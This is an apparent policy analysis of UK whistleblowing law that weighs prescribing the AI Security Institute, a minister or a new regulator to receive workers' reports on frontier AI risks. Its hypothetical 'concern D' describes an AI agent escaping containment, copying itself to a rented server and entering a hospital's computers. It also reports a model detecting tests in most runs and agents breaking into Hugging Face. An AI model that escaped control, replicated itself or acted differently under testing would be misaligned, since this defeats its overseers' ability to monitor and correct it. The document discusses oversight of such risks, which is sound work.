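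On the day Narayan spoke, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A company that openly refuses to let AISI test a model therefore does nothing unlawful, and an engineer who reported only the refusal would not be reporting a relevant failure.

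### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister about companies' use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs, one of whom published a transcript (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first passage, the directors wrote that this use of AI was accelerating development, and that nobody knew whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

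The letter also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also attributes to the letter the remark that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are the Prime Minister's own.

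Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter at greater length, including the directors' warning that AI systems could take over more of the development of AI while people become less able to monitor them. Faisal also reports Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Only Anthropic can count this, so AISI has to rely on what the company reports. An engineer there could tell AISI if such a figure was wrong.

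Staff may also know things that AISI's tests miss. Faisal reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary work, which staff see every day. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the directors signed the letter, describes agents that already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments inside AI companies.

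Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement. One is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Another is that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. None of the four mentions workers who report their own employer.

### Whether section 43F allows it

Section 43F of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a disclosure to "a person prescribed by an order", whether or not that person has statutory functions. MPs are one precedent for prescribing people without such functions. The NSPCC is a weaker precedent, because the Children Act 1989 gives it a statutory power to ask a court to take a child into care.

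AISI also does not need an Act of Parliament to receive a report. A government department can generally do anything a private person can, as long as no law forbids it, and AISI has tested models and funded research on that basis since 2023.

Legal personality is a harder question. AISI is a team of officials, not a corporation that could sue or sign a contract in its own name. The Interpretation Act 1978 provides that "person" in legislation normally includes "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate". Ministers could argue that AISI is an unincorporated body. A company defending a claim could reply that AISI is only part of a department, and that the entry therefore does not name a person.

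Section 43F gives ministers two ways to avoid that argument. They could list AISI's director, who is plainly a person, or its staff, because an order may specify "descriptions of persons". Alternatively, they could list the minister in charge, as they did for the sanctions offices, so that a disclosure to AISI would count as a disclosure to the minister.

Listing the minister is the safest choice legally, but somebody would first have to establish which minister is responsible for AISI. AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the web page where it posted de Zoete and Burnikell's letter still describes it as part of that department. But by the time the letter was posted, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had taken over online safety and data protection from the science department. A third department, the Cabinet Office, announced the appointment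 of AISI's vice-chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The web page may be out of date after the reorganisation, and the Cabinet Office's announcement does not prove that AISI moved there.

Whether AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office affects the drafting, because a secretary of state does not usually head that department. If it did belong there, the entry would probably have to name the Minister for the Cabinet Office. A later transfer of responsibilities could correct the minister's title, as one did when the business department split in 2023.

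### Two sample entries

These drafts show the main choices. The first names AISI and refers to its work. The second names a minister and describes a subject, assuming AISI is still in the science department.

| | Prescribed person | Description of matters |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | The AI Security Institute | Matters relating to the Institute's work on the safety and security of advanced artificial intelligence |
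| Draft 2 | The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | Risks to public safety or national security from the development, testing or use of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models, including matters that the AI Security Institute examines |

Ofcom's entry can rely on the Online Safety Act to explain which services it covers. No UK Act regulates frontier AI safety, and the two drafts handle this differently.

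Draft 1 would cover whatever AISI was working on at the time, which a minister can change by making a statement. Suppose this entry had existed in January 2025, and a worker had evidence that a company was hiding unlawful racial bias in a model. The worker could have cited the founding paper's references to discrimination, but a month later the company could have cited Kyle's statement against them. The worker might still have reasonably believed that the entry covered the report, but would have had a harder case because of a policy change that Parliament never voted on.

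The name could also go out of date. An order made in 2024 would have listed the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. A tribunal would probably have accepted that it was the same body, but a worker should not have to depend on that.

Draft 2 is more stable, but "the most capable" is vague. Other laws use the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities, which bring stricter duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A UK order could copy either number, but the engineer might not know how much computing the company had used, and a model just below the threshold could be as dangerous as one just above it.

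Ministers would do better to leave "the most capable" undefined. The Order does not define "child welfare and protection" in the NSPCC's entry, and section 43F requires only that the worker reasonably believed the entry covered the matter. An engineer who works on their company's leading model could easily show that. A worker at a small firm that had adapted an older model might not be able to, and ministers could drop the phrase if they wanted to protect that worker too.

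Draft 2 should also mention test results. Adding the words "including the accuracy and completeness of information that developers give to the AI Security Institute" would make clear that the engineer could report withheld results. Not every withheld result would be a relevant failure, because an order can change who may receive a disclosure but cannot add to the list of failures in section 43B.

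### The case for listing AISI

The arguments that follow are inferences from the 1996 Act, the Order and AISI's record, except those attributed to a named person or organisation.

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could understand a report about concern D (the agent's escape and the withheld results), but a local council's safety inspectors probably could not. In mid-2026 AISI's leaders included Jade Leung, who had led a governance team at OpenAI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Stan notes that AISI's testers have caught agents taking actions that nobody asked for.

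AISI may also be the safest place to send some of the evidence. The UK government said it created AISI partly because tests on national security subjects need "very sensitive knowledge" that only governments hold. If the engineer's evidence included secret test questions that AISI had supplied, sending them to another regulator might be an offence, and the engineer could lose protection. Returning them to AISI would be much less risky, though the engineer should still use any secure method AISI had specified.

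AISI's contact with the companies would be particularly useful for the withheld results, because AISI knows what each company sent it. Unlike any other body on the list, it could check part of the engineer's allegation without contacting anyone. If the engineer reported that the company had run 40 tests for biological risk and sent AISI the results of 31, AISI could check whether it had received 31.

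Once a model is on sale, AISI could also repeat the tests whose results were withheld. Suppose those results show that a certain series of questions gets the company's chatbot to guide a novice through making a pathogen. AISI could try the questions itself. It would need no legal power to do this, and the company would have no reason to suspect that anyone had disclosed the results, because AISI routinely tests models.

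AISI's founding paper supports giving it this role. The government noted there that AI companies lacked clear channels for sharing information with the state, that outsiders could not verify companies' own evaluations, and that AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary". The government proposed to support ways for companies to disclose information and for academics and the public to report harms. Prescribing AISI would add a route for employees, an obvious omission from that plan.

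An order prescribing AISI could also take effect within about two months, much sooner than a bill to create a regulator could. If Parliament did later create a regulator, ministers could move the entry to it, so listing AISI now would not commit them permanently.

Prescribing AISI would help the engineer most when managers are hiding the results. Complaining internally first allows many workers to make a wider disclosure later, but here it would warn the people responsible. If AISI were on the list, the engineer could go to it directly under the easier test in section 43F.

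A listing would also help if AISI failed to act on the engineer's report. Reporting to a prescribed person first is one way to qualify for protection when making a wider disclosure, so the engineer would have a stronger case for going to the EU's AI Office, or even to a newspaper. A report to AISI does not currently count for this purpose.

### What AISI could do without legal powers

The most obvious objection is that AISI could not investigate properly. It cannot enter an office, question staff, order a company to preserve evidence or fine anyone. Ganz and Koch consider a recipient's power to act as important as the protection itself. ControlAI would go further and give a regulator power to license developers and prohibit dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break out of a test environment.

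Ministers could answer part of this objection by requiring AISI to refer reports to bodies that do have powers. The table shows how that might work for different versions of concern D.

| The engineer reports that | AISI could | AISI could refer the report to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered a hospital's computers | Explain to the hospital how the agent behaves | The police, the health and safety authority and, if it took patients' data, the Information Commission |
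| The agent copied itself to a rented server | Advise the company on finding and stopping it | The health and safety authority, if there was a material risk |
| The company hid results showing that a model on sale helps people make pathogens | Repeat the tests | The Health Secretary, who does not regulate AI companies |
| The company hid similar results for a model it uses only internally | Ask for access, which the company can refuse | No UK body with clear power over the model |

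Referral works best where another law already applies, such as when an AI agent hacks into a hospital's systems. It is least useful when a dangerous model stays inside the company, because there may be no UK authority that can make the company change anything.

The order that listed AISI could not impose a duty to refer reports, because section 43F lets ministers name recipients and describe the matters they cover, but not tell a recipient what to do with a report. While AISI remains part of a department, its minister could instruct it to refer reports and could publish the instruction. An Act would be more secure, because a later minister could withdraw the instruction just as easily.

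A referral policy should include:

- a deadline for deciding where to send the report, since an escaped agent may still be running
- a rule that AISI passes on the evidence but not the engineer's name, unless the engineer agrees or there is an immediate danger to life
- a follow-up, so that AISI can tell the engineer whether the other body accepted the report.

AISI would have more freedom to refer reports than the Information Commission or the CMA, because no special statutory restriction on sharing applies to it. It would still have to respect data protection law and ordinary duties of confidence. It could usually justify sending evidence of a serious danger to the police or a safety regulator easily. Sending that evidence to the EU's AI Office would be harder to justify, even though the Office might be the only authority with power over the company's risk assessment.

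Referral would not solve one problem. If AISI were listed, an engineer who feared that the company would destroy evidence could no longer rely on the evidence condition to go to a journalist, yet AISI could not stop the company from deleting its logs. The engineer would need to send AISI copies of the most important evidence at the start, and only as much as AISI needed.

### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

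AISI also needs companies' permission to do its main job, testing their models. If it hopes to test a company's next model, it has a reason not to press that company about an employee's report. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Companies might share less with AISI if they came to see its testers as collecting evidence against them.

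A worker's report is one of the few sources of information that does not depend on the company's consent, so such reports become more useful as companies give AISI less access. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, AISI could not test the model before release, but an employee who had seen dangerous results could still have told AISI about them.

The events of September also suggest that AISI would not keep its access just by avoiding difficult subjects. The US official Stan quotes said the White House wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and did not complain about anything AISI had done. Refusing to hear from workers would not have changed that reason. A company that withdrew access soon after a critical report would also have to explain itself to ministers.

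AISI could reduce the conflict by separating the people who receive reports from those who negotiate access, as the FCA already does with its whistleblowing team and its investigators. AISI's testers could then deal with a company normally, without knowing which of its employees had made reports. To check an allegation about missing test results, the intake team could ask the testers for the complete record of what every company had sent, so that the request would not reveal which company was accused.

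### Closeness to ministers and industry

An engineer might doubt that AISI would act against a company that the government was trying to attract. AISI's staff are civil servants, and its work has become part of the Prime Minister's diplomacy. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked AISI to publish its letter on the day he announced his principles, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. He offered companies AISI's help with evaluating their models. Leung, AISI's vice-chair, also advises the government's AI Taskforce.

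The letter shows that this closeness can be useful, because a warning from two officials reached Parliament within a day. An engineer's evidence of a similar danger might also reach the Prime Minister quickly if it were given to AISI, but would be unlikely to if it were given to a local council. But the letter supported a policy that Burnham wanted to announce, so it does not show what AISI would do with evidence that embarrassed him, such as proof that ministers had ignored an earlier warning.

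Parliament would be the natural check on AISI, but a Commons committee has complained of difficulty arranging a meeting with it. In a letter that UK Parliament published in September 2026, the committee wrote that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to its request, then offered a date when MPs were away. A whistleblower might not wait as long, but the delay is a reason to set AISI a deadline for replies, as the EU has done for its AI Office.

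Naming a minister in the Order would weaken accountability further, because ministers don't have to publish the annual reports. The minister could promise to publish figures anyway, combining or delaying any details that might identify a company.

People also move between government and AI companies. In another letter on UK Parliament's website, a committee raised concerns about a lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes his dealings with the company while in office as limited and finds no suggestion that he took any decision in expectation of the job.

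The risk is more likely to come from an AISI official who used to work for the company being reported, or hopes to work there next, than from Clifford or Sunak, who would not handle an engineer's report. AISI could hardly avoid hiring such people, because few others know how frontier developers work. It could require staff to declare past employers, shareholdings and job applications, and keep anyone with a recent connection away from the report. The engineer should be able to ask for this before naming the company.

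Listing AISI would also let MPs receive the same disclosures, so an engineer who thought AISI was too close to the government could go to an opposition MP instead. However, the engineer might send the MP's office detailed instructions for misusing a model when a description of the danger would have been enough.

### Confidentiality and freedom of information

An engineer might worry that the company could use a freedom of information request to see the report. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to records that AISI holds, because AISI is part of a government department. Anyone can make a request, including a company or its lawyers.

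Several exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act would help AISI refuse to release an engineer's report. It could usually withhold the engineer's name as personal data, and could often withhold what the engineer wrote if someone could sue over its release as a breach of confidence. Other exemptions protect national security, commercial interests and people's safety. In some cases AISI could also refuse to confirm that it held a report, which matters because confirming it could start a search for the source.

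These exemptions have different tests, and some require officials to weigh the public interest in releasing the information. AISI would need a policy for applying them before the first report arrived. Keeping whistleblowers' identities in a separate file would also help prevent officials from releasing them by mistake when answering requests about the company's models.

The objection applies to many other prescribed persons. The FCA and the Health and Safety Executive are subject to the same Act and still receive confidential reports. The FCA has even answered requests about how its whistleblowing team works. The law on information requests is therefore a reason to prepare carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving AISI off the list.

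Accidental disclosure is probably the greater danger, because AISI's testers speak regularly to a small number of people at each company, and one careless question could reveal which engineer was the source. Asking every company the same question would be safer for the engineer, but might take too long if the model was about to go on sale.

AISI's staff are also not subject to the specific criminal penalties that some regulators' staff face for revealing confidential information. They could still face disciplinary action and, for some kinds of secret, prosecution. An Act could create such an offence for AISI. Unless one does, AISI should not promise the engineer more secrecy than it can provide.

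### False reassurance

If AISI were on the list, workers could easily assume, wrongly, that it could stop a dangerous release or protect them if their employer learned of the disclosure. An engineer who believed this might reveal their name too early, or not go to the police about an AI agent that was already attacking someone.

Ministers should take this objection most seriously, because it describes a way a listing could leave a worker worse off. Most of the other objections concern weaknesses that AISI has whether or not it is listed. An engineer who goes to AISI today already has to accept its lack of powers and its dependence on the companies, and has less legal protection than if it were listed.

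The best reply is to tell workers, before they disclose anything, what AISI can and cannot do. AISI could state on its reporting page that it is not a regulator, cannot order a company to delay a release, and cannot intervene in a dispute with an employer. It could also explain when it would share a report and when workers should immediately contact the police or a regulator.

Ministers should list AISI through its responsible minister, using an entry like draft 2 with the added words on test results, but only once AISI has a secure way to receive reports, trained staff and a published referral policy. Without these, an engineer could satisfy every condition of section 43F and still find that nobody at AISI was ready to read the evidence.

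## Whether a new AI regulator should be prescribed

A regulator could have the powers that AISI lacks, such as the power to order a company to hand over logs or stop using a model. The UK has no such regulator for frontier AI. Two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws in autumn 2026, but the Business Secretary rejected them in December. Ministers may therefore have to decide who receives workers' reports long before Parliament creates a regulator, if it ever does.

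### Ten gaps in the UK's rules

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee) published *Guardrails for growth*. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee identified ten "critical gaps" in the UK's framework for AI safety, the last of which is "Insufficient protection for whistleblowers".

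The committee devotes about one page to whistleblowers. Its summary does not name a body to receive their reports, mention the Order or explain how a regulator would relate to AISI. In the summary, the committee writes that voluntary cooperation with AISI does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. It wants the government to protect and strengthen AISI's work.

"Insufficient protection" could mean several things. Independent researchers who test a model without a contract have no protection, and Parliament would have to amend the *Employment Rights Act 1996* to help them. The engineer in London already has protection but lacks a suitable recipient, which ministers could add to the Order. A government could accept the committee's tenth point and say that it had acted after dealing with only one of these problems.

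Some of the committee's other gaps matter just as much to the engineer, because filling them would create legal duties that a company could break. The table shows how filling them would affect concern D, the escaped agent and the withheld test results.

| Gap | If Parliament filled it | Effect on a report of concern D |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory power to gain access to models | A public body could demand models and test results | Withholding the results could breach a legal obligation |
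| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Companies would have to contain models during tests | The escape could show a breach even if it endangered nobody |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Companies would have to report serious escapes | Hiding the escape would be a separate breach |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A public body could order the company to stop using the model | The report could lead to action while the agent was still running |

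The Business Committee also suggests a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would resemble employers' duty to the public under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A broad duty would help whistleblowers, since a worker could report a badly tested model without identifying the exact rule the developer had broken. But the duty would be harder for a regulator to enforce, because the company could dispute what it required.

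Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal response should come in January 2027.

### What former staff told MPs

The Business Committee took evidence from three panels on 13 October, according to its page for the session, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both former OpenAI researchers. The second included policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The third included AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

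Kokotajlo said OpenAI staff had faced pressure to play down concerns, according to City AM's *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler, who left in late 2024, described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", but accepted that the culture may have changed since.

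These are the recollections of two people who left because they disagreed with the company or have since criticised it. They do not show how OpenAI treats its London staff today, but they illustrate a limit of whistleblowing law. A company does not normally break the law by asking staff to use milder words or by keeping a forecast private, so an engineer who reported only that pressure would not be reporting a relevant failure, whoever received the report.

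The forecast itself might be different if it gave good reasons to think that a model already on sale would soon help people make weapons. The engineer could then report the danger to a prescribed regulator, which could read the forecast without anyone publishing it. Without such a regulator, an engineer whose managers have blocked publication has to choose between staying silent and disclosing more widely.

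The committee planned to press the companies on this kind of information. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it said it might ask whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and "unauthorised replication". Concern D would be an example of such replication if the agent had copied itself to a rented server.

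Byrne gave his view of the answers the next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). He described "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed, and said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne wants new rules, so he may be exaggerating ordinary disagreement between competitors. The officials' admission matters more to a whistleblower, because it meant no regulator was on the way.

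The inquiry remains open, which gives workers another possible route. The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it a crime to punish someone for evidence given to a parliamentary committee, unless the evidence was given in bad faith. An engineer who answered one of the committee's calls for evidence could rely on that Act even if the subject was missing from the Order. But a private email to Byrne might not count as evidence to the inquiry. The engineer should ask the committee's staff how to submit material confidentially before sending any.

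### Which body would hold the powers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, had called for a new regime two months earlier. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but "no single body" coordinates them. It also argued that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

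The Order could easily refer to a body like this. The entry might cover its functions under the new Act, and a developer that skipped due diligence would have breached a legal obligation. But the human rights committee concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to redress. If Parliament limited the body to those subjects, the engineer could tell it that a recruitment model rejected women unfairly, but might struggle to explain why it should receive the log of an agent's escape. The Act would need to mention physical danger and loss of control for the new entry to cover concern D.

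Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a different kind of body in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in 2023 and again in March 2025. Neither version became law. The bill would have created an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators' responsibilities, accredit independent auditors and help the regulators take a consistent approach. Ministers would also have had to make regulations requiring businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe and ethical use.

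The AI Authority would have been a sensible place to send a report that fitted nobody else's remit, since finding such gaps was part of its job. The Order could have named it and referred to its functions. But the Authority would mainly have been a coordinator, and the bill gave it much less power over individual companies than Ofcom or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has. An engineer's report might have shown the Authority that nobody regulated containment, but the Authority might still have been unable to inspect the company's test environment.

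The Business Committee plans to assess the new protections proposed in the government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence on companies' safety testing and incident reporting. The bill extends the security duties in the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, and requires faster reporting of serious incidents. Each sector's regulators enforce the rules, so the bill does not depend on creating a single new body.

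How a change to this regime would affect whistleblowers depends on which regulator gains the new functions. Ofgem's entry in the Order covers its functions under the 2018 regulations, so workers could report to it on any new functions it gained under them. The Information Commission's entry leaves out network security. If Parliament made the Commission responsible for the security of AI developers, ministers would also have to amend its entry. Otherwise, the engineer who reported a security failure to the Commission might not be clearly covered by section 43F.

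A cyber security law also fits only part of concern D. It could require a company to secure its computers and report an agent that broke out through them. But it would be an awkward place for a duty to disclose that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because a model can have that ability on a secure network.

### The government's objection to a UK law

Ministers have at times left open the possibility of a law and at other times ruled it out. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the human rights committee that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The Business Committee also says that adoption depends on trust, but concludes that trust requires legislation.

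In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

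Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that the UK would be worse off if it legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal requirement. Constantin adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

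Parts of this argument are reasonable. The Business Committee itself acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's legal reach. If the UK required tests that a company did not want, the company might release its model elsewhere first. The UK is also a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is legally correct, but it does not answer Reynolds's worry that a company might choose not to sell there. A better answer is that UK access is already uncertain without a law, as AISI found in September when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If frontier developers keep releasing their best models in the EU now that the AI Office can enforce their duties, Reynolds's prediction will look less likely.

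Other senior figures want tougher rules. Constantin reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law. PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports that the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation two days before Reynolds's interview, after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption.

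Reynolds's argument about mandatory testing has little bearing on the Order, even if he is right. Adding an AI regulator to the Order would make it easier for workers in Great Britain to prove that they had reported wrongdoing properly. It would not make any company test a model, apply for a licence or delay a release. London staff of American companies have the same whistleblowing rights as other workers in Great Britain, wherever the company built its models.

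A company could still react by keeping sensitive results from its London office. Fewer people could then report a problem, and outsiders would struggle to notice. But the company's British researchers would lose information they need for their work, and moving the results to San Francisco or Paris would show them to colleagues who already have AI-specific recipients for their disclosures. Few companies would gain enough to make this worthwhile.

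### What Anthropic would not give the committee

The government's position relies on companies' cooperation, and a dispute about a report on Anthropic illustrates the extent of that cooperation. METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted parts of the published report, and Byrne asked for the full version.

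In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf to release the omitted information. She wrote that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that leaving it out made METR's work harder to verify. In a reply of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing information did not justify withholding it from a committee.

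Suppose an engineer in London had the full report and wanted to send it to Byrne. As an MP, he is a prescribed person, but only for matters the Order lists for someone else, and no entry mentions the pace of AI research. Adding frontier AI to the Order would solve that problem, but the redacted pages might show rapid progress without showing a danger or a breach of any duty. They would then not support a qualifying disclosure to anyone.

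A regulator with power to demand documents would not need a whistleblower for this, because it could order Anthropic to produce the whole report and could itself keep the report confidential. A whistleblower would be more useful if the company supplied an altered copy, or if the regulator did not know to ask for an important document.

### Creating a regulator and adding it to the Order

If ministers changed their minds, Parliament would have to pass an Act, and the order of its parts would matter to workers. The Act and the instruments made under it would need to:

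1. create the regulator as a legal person, which would avoid the doubt about whether AISI is one
2. put duties on frontier developers, such as containing models and reporting serious incidents
3. let the regulator demand information, inspect companies and stop dangerous activity
4. allow it to share evidence with AISI, the police and other authorities, and make it an offence for its staff to reveal confidential information improperly
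5. add the regulator to the Order with a suitable description of matters
6. set a start date for each of these.

Ministers could take the fifth step by order under section 43F once the regulator existed. That would be quick, but somebody would have to remember to do it, and the Security Industry Authority joined the list 25 years after Parliament passed the Act that created it. It would be better to put the entry in a schedule to the Act that creates the AI regulator. MPs and peers could then debate the entry's wording alongside the duties it referred to, and ministers could normally still amend it by order if the regulator's work changed.

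The description could take several forms.

| Description of matters | What the engineer could report | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the frontier AI Act | A breach of the developer's duties | Leaves out a danger that breaks no duty |
| Matters relating to the regulator's functions under the Act | Breaches, and any risk the Act tells the regulator to monitor | The engineer has to find out what those functions are |
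| Risks to the public from developing, testing or using frontier AI | A danger, whether or not it breaks a duty | Could cover risks that the regulator has no power to reduce |

Combining the second and third options would work best. The reference to functions would expand the entry whenever Parliament gave the regulator a new function, and the plain description of risks would tell workers what the entry meant without their having to search the Act. "AI safety" alone would be a poor description. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. An engineer worried about loss of control should not have to convince a tribunal that this concern belongs to a disputed field.

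The regulator's entry on the list should start as soon as it has people who can receive reports securely, even if the companies' duties begin later. Ofcom's online safety entry worked this way. If the engineer learned that the company planned to ignore an upcoming duty to keep containment logs, they could report the likely breach before the duty began.

Parliament would also have to decide whether AISI should become the regulator or stay separate and advise it. If AISI became the regulator, its testers would gain legal powers and workers would have one obvious place to report concerns. But companies that now share models voluntarily might bring lawyers to every meeting, which is roughly what officials fear. If AISI stayed separate, it might keep more of the companies' goodwill, but workers would face two similar bodies. An engineer who reported to AISI because its staff had tested the model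 could lose the protection of section 43F if only the regulator was on the list.

The new regulator and AISI should therefore both be on the list if they remain separate. They could pass reports to each other, as the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority do. The regulator could lead investigations while AISI repeats tests. An engineer who reported to the less suitable body would still have told a prescribed person.

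A new AI regulator would still take years to set up. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, four years after the government proposed the regime. Even if ministers promised an AI bill in their January reply, an engineer with evidence of a safety risk in 2027 would almost certainly need another recipient for it.

### What ministers could do before then

A minister is the quickest recipient to add. The earlier draft entry for AISI named the science secretary, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now handles both science and business. Its minister, Reynolds, is therefore the natural choice. He is already on the Order for company misconduct and consumer safety, so ministers would only have to add frontier AI to his entry.

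It is less certain that a report to AISI would then count as a report to Reynolds. Narayan wrote to Byrne from the Cabinet Office, while Onwurah addressed Narayan at both departments, and officials from both joined AISI's director before the Business Committee. To be safe, the order could prescribe both the Business Secretary and the Minister for the Cabinet Office for the same matters, and mention AISI in the description. The engineer could then report to AISI without having to know which department employed its staff.

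If Reynolds were named, an engineer might doubt that a minister who opposes AI legislation would welcome evidence that the UK needs it. The minister would not open the reports himself, and AISI's staff could assess them. But the reports could show whether voluntary cooperation was failing, so the government should commit to publishing at least the number it receives each year.

Widening another regulator's entry would be less useful unless ministers also widened its powers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the only one for which ministers could do both without an Act. The local council probably enforces health and safety law at an AI company's office at present, but the 1998 regulations that divide workplaces between councils and HSE also list activities for which HSE is always responsible. If ministers added developing frontier models to that list, HSE would gain its usual inspection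 powers over the company, and the HSE entry in the Order would cover the work without amendment.

This could help if an agent escaped and interfered with a hospital, because HSE could prohibit further tests until the company had made them safe. The 1998 regulations also let HSE and a council agree to transfer responsibility for particular premises, so they could start with one company's office. HSE would need AISI's help to understand the logs, and health and safety law would still barely cover withheld results that endangered nobody.

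Ministers could close the gap for every industry by letting MPs receive reports of any relevant failure. At present, MPs can receive reports only on matters that the Order already assigns to another prescribed person. Changing one line of the Order would protect an engineer who told an MP about concern D, and workers in fields whose absence from the Order nobody has noticed yet.

If MPs could receive every kind of disclosure, the evidence condition in section 43G of the 1996 Act would never apply, because it requires that nobody is prescribed for the failure. A worker who feared that their employer would destroy documents would have to go to an MP, who has no power to stop it, or qualify for a wider disclosure in another way. MPs' offices are also poorly equipped to store disclosures containing instructions for making a pathogen.

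A general whistleblowing office could handle disclosures better. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has introduced bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set and oversee standards for how organisations treat disclosures. Such an office could take a report from an engineer who did not know where to send it, protect their identity and make sure another body responded. It would benefit workers in every sector, and might have given the FCA's critics somewhere to take their complaints.

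But creating the office would need an Act, so it would not be much faster than creating an AI regulator. The office would also need somebody to send concern D to. If no public body could enforce containment or demand the withheld results, the office could only record that the report had gone unanswered.

| Interim option | Legal change | Who could act on concern D | Must the recipient publish figures? |
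|---|---|---|---|
| Business Secretary, with AISI receiving reports | An order under section 43F | AISI, with the company's consent, or a body to which it refers the report | No |
| HSE | Amend the 1998 enforcement regulations | HSE, if there is a material risk to health or safety | Yes |
| MPs, for any relevant failure | An order under section 43F | Nobody directly | No |
| General whistleblowing office | An Act | Another body, if one has the power | Depends on the Act |

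Ministers should begin with the first option, once AISI has the secure intake and referral policy the role requires. They should also give HSE responsibility for the most dangerous testing. Neither step depends on the argument about access to foreign models or prevents Parliament from creating a regulator later. The Act creating the regulator could transfer the frontier AI entry to it on the day it opened. The Act should also state that a report already made to the minister counts as a report to the regulator, so that engineers who came forward early would not have to resend their evidence.
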